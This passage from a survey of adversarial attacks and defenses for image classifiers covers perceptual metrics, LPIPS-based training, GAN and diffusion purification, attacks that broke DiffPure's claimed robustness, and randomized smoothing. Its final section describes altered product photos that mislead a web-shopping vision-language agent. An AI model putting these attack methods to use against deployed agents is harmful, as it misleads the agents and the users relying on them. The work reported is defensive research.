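| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Allowing 0.4 pixels of flow on top of the additive attack cut accuracy from 36% to 23%. It also lowered both distances, even though it gave the attacker more ways to change the image. The distances probably fell because further change doesn't improve the attack's loss once the classifier is wrong, and with some flow available the search reaches that point using less noise.

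In these experiments, the authors computed LPIPS and SSIM only after the attack had finished, and they still set the attacker's limits in gray levels and pixels. In a final experiment, they removed those limits and searched for the misclassified image with the smallest LPIPS distance. Every attack on the additively trained network succeeded. Combining flow with addition cut the average LPIPS distance by about a third compared with addition alone. It also cut 1 − SSIM by a similar proportion, even though the search had not targeted that measure.

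### Do the metrics match what people notice?

Jordan and colleagues did not show their images to human subjects, so their conclusions about visibility depend entirely on the two metrics. LPIPS fell only 7%, from 2.83 to 2.63, and nothing in the paper indicates whether a person could see the difference. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), from the month before, avoided this problem by using human judgments to guide the search, but that requires a person's time for every attack.

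Four months later, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested several measures against human perception. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it. The analysis used the 42 participants who passed every attention check. If a measure matches perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph should be about the same distance from the original by that measure.

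No pixel norm passed the study's test. Two of the perturbations each changed 288 red values in the cat picture, one at random positions and the other around the eyes. At equal strength, the two have the same size under every norm, but the typical participant noticed the scattered one at 62 gray levels and the one around the eyes at 37. The researchers also rejected 1 − SSIM, which fitted the data less well than the ℓ3 norm. This result weakens half of Jordan and colleagues' evidence on visibility, though only for additive changes, since the study included no rotations or flow.

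The study tested a distance based on a classifier's last hidden layer, which is simpler than LPIPS, but it did not test LPIPS itself. Just-noticeable PGD noise on the macaw had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered red dots. This makes sense because adversarial noise is designed to disturb a network's features, so a distance computed from such features can greatly overstate how visible the noise is.

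An attacker can also cause the opposite error, a small LPIPS distance between images that look different. LPIPS is the output of a neural network, so an attacker could look for such images with the same kind of gradient search that fools a classifier. Jordan and colleagues' last experiment is the most exposed to this because it minimized LPIPS directly. The matching fall in 1 − SSIM offers only a little reassurance, given how SSIM compared with human judgments.

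### Training against a perceptual metric

Later researchers made the metrics part of the attack. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, constrained the perturbation by SSIM instead of a norm and fooled adversarially trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, added SSIM to the objective of existing attacks, with a weight that adjusts to how hard each image is to attack.

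Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS for defense. Their perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max form of ordinary adversarial training but lets the attacker use any image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. The distance comes either from a separate network, AlexNet, or from the classifier that is being trained. An LPIPS limit has no simple formula for moving an image back inside it, so their strongest attack maximizes

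(classifier's margin of error) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

and adjusts λ until the altered image x′ stays within the limit ε.

They also ran the human test that the 2019 paper lacked. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and judged whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgments on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Two of the attacks work directly against an LPIPS limit, so the metric held up reasonably well even when attackers were optimizing against it. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, at most 21 points, so it is weak evidence about whether LPIPS is right for any single image.

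On CIFAR-10, they compared the following accuracies (in percent). "All four" is the share of images that a network got right under every one of the four attacks before it:

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Flow | Recoloring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Flow | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
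| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Although its training included none of the four attacks, the LPIPS-trained network did better against all of them together than a network trained on the worst of the four at each step. It also resisted the flow attack better than the network trained on that attack, by more than 10 points. This is a counterexample to Jordan and colleagues' rule that training on an attack alone gives the best defense against it. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that LPIPS gives similar distances to different attacks when they are about equally visible, so one limit can cover them all. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit large enough to cover them all would be too large to train on.

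Compared with ℓ∞ training, LPIPS training lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 20 points. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best LPIPS-trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under five unseen attacks together, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on one of them. The LPIPS attack still reduced the accuracy of the most resistant ImageNet-100 network to 2.4%.

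### Robustness to many attacks at once

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each model on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained on exactly that attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specialized network.

The highest average score over all the attacks was 68, and the highest worst-case score, meaning a model's score on its single worst attack, was 3.3. The top two models by worst-case score had both trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks, and one of them was Laidlaw and colleagues' network. All 16 models did worse than random guessing on their worst attack. Changes that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist, which agrees with what Jordan and colleagues had found for additively trained networks. Longer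 training on LPIPS-bounded attacks raised the average score but lowered the worst-case one. Dai and colleagues admitted only models with no optimization loop at test time, because their attacks might give inaccurate results on other models. The ranking therefore cannot include projection defenses such as INC.

Researchers still study attacks defined by ℓp norms, as in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). One reason is probably that ℓp limits are easier to enforce. Moving an image back inside an ℓ∞ limit takes one clipping operation per pixel, while Laidlaw and colleagues' version of PGD for LPIPS approximates that step with an iterative search.

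## 2020 to 2026: from GAN projection to diffusion purification

INC relied on the guess that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, which is hard to test because nobody has an exact description of that manifold. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) therefore built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed photographs, on 69,480 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes. They then replaced every picture with the closest one they could find in the generator's range, measuring closeness by LPIPS plus the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly in the range, so representation error does not affect the results.

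### Attacks inside and outside the range

They trained classifiers on two kinds of attack. A pixel attack changes each color value by up to 4/255 and can take the image out of the range. A latent attack changes each number in the latent code by up to 0.02, so the image stays in the range. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 50 PGD steps for each attack:

| Trained on | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
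|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

The ordinary network failed almost completely under both attacks, so adversarial examples were plentiful inside the range as well as outside it. The 2017 pair search on CelebA had produced similar evidence. However, the latent limit restricts changes to the code, not to the image, so some of these attacks may have visibly changed the picture.

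The third row bears on the 2019 argument that a classifier with no adversarial pairs in the generator's range has no adversarial examples near real images. Latent training raised accuracy under latent attacks from 0.3% to 27.5%, but accuracy under pixel attacks stayed near zero. A large gain inside the range gave almost no protection outside it, and a poor generator cannot be the reason. This is not a strict counterexample, because the network was still far from robust inside the range.

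Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, which trains on both attacks, nearly matched pixel training under pixel attacks and had higher clean accuracy. It also did better against attacks that neither network had trained on. Its accuracy was 32% under simulated fog and 51% under an ℓ2 attack, compared with 20% and 42% for pixel training. On the original photographs, which lie outside the range, it still did better under fog and ℓ2 attacks but was about three percentage points less accurate under PGD.

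One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the improvement came from the generator or just from a greater variety of attacks during training. The paper has no control that would separate the two, and the 2019 MNIST experiment had a similar gap. Another reviewer considered the "exact" manifold artificial, because a generator can produce realistic pictures without modeling the underlying images accurately. In their reply, the authors added a test that projected images before classifying them. Three reviewers dismissed the result because the attack ignored the projection, as the attacks in the first tests of INC had. The meta-reviewer liked the dataset but wrote, "I don't believe the claim that this defense works."

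Lin, Lau and colleagues also cited a different explanation of adversarial examples, which Andrew Ilyas, the first author of the December 2017 defense, had published with another group in 2019. In this account, classifiers learn patterns that predict the label in natural images but that a small perturbation can change. A perturbation can then carry features of the wrong class, so the classifier's answer is not arbitrary, although the 2017 paper had supposed it was. If this is right, a defense that removes such patterns also discards information that the classifier uses on clean images. INC's loss of 13 points on clean faces is consistent with this, although representation error could also explain it.

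### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Their defense, DiffPure, does not search for the closest image in a range. It first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise n:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

The factor α falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise setting t rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a small amount of fresh noise as it goes, and the classifier receives the result. For CIFAR-10, the authors usually set t to 0.1. With color values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change that an 8/255 attack can make to any value.

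This much noise hides the fine pattern of the attack but leaves the larger shapes, from which the model can rebuild a picture. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together, in KL divergence, as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the object, so accuracy under attack first rises with t and then falls. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. This bound is smallest at t = 0, when the defense does nothing, so it does not guarantee that purification moves an image closer to the clean one.

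INC used a small GAN and lost whatever its 128-number code could not express. DiffPure avoids this limit because its noisy image has as many numbers as the input. Diffusion models also tend to cover the full variety of their training data, while GANs often omit parts of it. The noise DiffPure adds still removes some detail, but the defender chooses how much to add. These differences made purification practical on ImageNet, where Nie and colleagues reported 67.8% accuracy on clean images and 40.9% under attack at ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, using a ResNet-50 classifier.

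They also compared DiffPure with gradient-descent projection using a newer GAN, StyleGAN2. The classifier had to tell whether a celebrity was wearing glasses, and the attack used BPDA, averaged over the randomness, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Projection gave 97.8% accuracy on clean photographs but 10.8% under attack, compared with 93.8% and 90.6% for DiffPure. StyleGAN2 probably reproduced the inputs so closely that it reproduced the perturbations too.

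However, this comparison favors diffusion. BPDA treats the cleaning step as if it barely changed the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean inputs and finds that blurring and JPEG compression change them little, while diffusion purifiers change them much more. For diffusion purifiers, BPDA's gradient therefore poorly reflects how the whole system behaves, so high accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness.

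### How robust is DiffPure?

The main result was 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This was 5.4 points above the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Nie and colleagues attacked the complete defense, but storing every denoising step to compute the gradient takes too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver.

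Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint gradient had made the defense look much stronger than it was. When they computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process, PGD with averaging cut accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when it used the adjoint gradient. With the better gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.6% and BPDA left it at 81.5%. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

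Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, saved memory by recomputing the denoising process one segment at a time, and they gave the attack an additional objective at intermediate steps. Their attack also reduced ImageNet accuracy with ResNet-50 from 40.9% to 28.1%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient and averaged it over 20 random draws at each of 200 steps. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for two sizes of classifier:

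| Evaluation | Attack | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened denoising | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, full gradient | — | 45.83 |

Doubling the number of draws or steps changed Li and colleagues' result by less than half a point. DiffAttack, a quite different method, came within a point of that result, so about 46% is probably close to the limit for gradient attacks that do not know the random draws. This is well below the 65% for the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had seemed to beat.

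Comparing gradient attacks with black-box ones, a common check for gradient masking, would have missed the problem. Kang and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy was about 83% under two black-box attacks and 71% under the adjoint attack, so the adjoint attack looked like the stronger test. DiffPure's randomness probably hampered the black-box attacks too, since the same image can get a different answer each time.

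DiffPure was also promoted as resistant to attacks that nobody had trained for. Nie and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under a flow attack, compared with 46% for an LPIPS-trained network. They left out Laidlaw and colleagues' other version of that network, which had reached 64.5%. The 55% is probably too high as well, since attacks with better gradients lowered the other figures. Li and colleagues modified the diffusion model, training it to start from noisy attacked images and end at clean ones. Under their stronger attacks, this purifier was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure, and against unseen attacks it was much more robust than adversarial training.

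### Randomness or removal?

Nie and colleagues had found that removing the random noise from the denoising stage cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact random draws that the defense would use. A version of the defense that was random only when adding noise lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew those draws. A version that was random in both adding noise and denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the draws for both stages. They concluded that diffusion purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness and are weak at removing perturbations.

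Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report 16.8% accuracy when the attacker knows the random draws. An attacker would not normally know them unless the random seed leaked, so 46% is the better estimate of accuracy for a defender who uses fresh, secret noise on every image. The 16.8% is closer to what the purifier achieves without randomness. An attacker cannot close the gap by averaging over many draws, because the perturbation that works best on average is usually weaker than one designed for a particular draw.

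Liu and Wei also tested whether purification restores the original image. In their CIFAR-10 tests, purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between the attacked images and the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. SSIM, a perceptual measure of similarity, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew on ImageNet and when they used uniform noise instead of an attack.

Yet they did find some real protection. With the random draws fixed, they purified many slightly different versions of one image and measured how far the results spread. The average distance from the center shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The classifier therefore receives a perturbation about a quarter as large, applied to an image that differs from the original. Among the purifiers they tested, those that compressed perturbations more also improved robustness more under fixed draws. The compression mostly affects perturbations that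 move off the manifold and leaves those along it largely intact, a weakness INC shared.

The two papers disagree mainly about what counts as purification. Liu and colleagues call the removal of perturbations weak, while Liu and Wei regard compression as a real defense even though it does not recover the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports Liu and Wei's description. In its tests, purifiers rarely restored the original response and more often smoothed perturbations into a consistent direction.

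More realistic reconstructions are not reliably harder to attack either. Nie and colleagues had credited part of DiffPure's success to the quality and variety of the images that diffusion models generate. Liu and Wei checked this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Purification brought the attacked images closer to the clean set, but across purifiers and noise levels, closer matches were not consistently associated with higher robustness.

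### A guarantee from noise

Noise and denoising can also give a provable guarantee, through a method called randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. If a noisy copy has a probability p of more than one half of getting the winning label, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

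R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p too low to be useful. Denoised smoothing therefore cleans each copy before classifying it, and Liu and Wei credit Carlini and colleagues with showing that a diffusion model can do the cleaning. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single classifier, so it holds for any denoiser, and a poor one only lowers p.

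The guarantee covers every attacker, including one who knows the whole system, but only for ℓ2 changes smaller than R. An R of 0.32 is too small to cover a full 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10, which can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7, or a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge. The guarantee also ensures only that the vote stays the same, whether or not it is correct. The defender has to estimate p from samples, which leaves a small chance of error, and Li and colleagues consider the computation needed for sampling a serious obstacle in practice. DiffPure normally classifies a single purified copy, so it does not get this guarantee.

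### Attacks that noise does not wash out

Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak (2025) combines the two subjects of Dimakis's early work by using perceptual measures such as LPIPS to guide an attack on generative defenses. The attack makes broad, smooth changes instead of adding fine noise, and a denoiser has trouble removing them because they resemble ordinary image content. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is not directly comparable with the 46%, because the attack is not restricted to the usual ℓp limits. The purifier proposed in *TARO* did much better, but that result comes from the paper's own test.

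Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that reads web pages as images. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose the requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. The attacker could change each color value by up to 64/255, which was enough to be visible, but people could still recognize the products.

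Existing purifiers often resize their input to the diffusion model's resolution, here 256 by 256 pixels. Purifying images this way lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in clean photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points.

On the shop pages, the tiled purifier lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 3 points. The agent kept 85.0% accuracy against attackers who did not know about the purifier and had designed their changes to survive ordinary web image processing. With JPEG compression, coarser colors or added noise instead, it kept at most 40.0%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. The purifier used more noise in the regions it rated most important, but this gave no measurable benefit over purifying the whole page at one noise level.

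An attacker who knew the defense was much more effective. On 60 pages, accuracy with the purifier fell from 87.5% against a wider set of attacks to 57.5%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 70%. Accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A purifier with a stronger noise setting kept accuracy at 80.8% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points. Lin, Guo and colleagues describe the purifiers' figures as upper bounds. Their attack averaged over only two random draws per step, compared with the 20 that Li and colleagues used against DiffPure, so a more thorough attack might reduce accuracy further.
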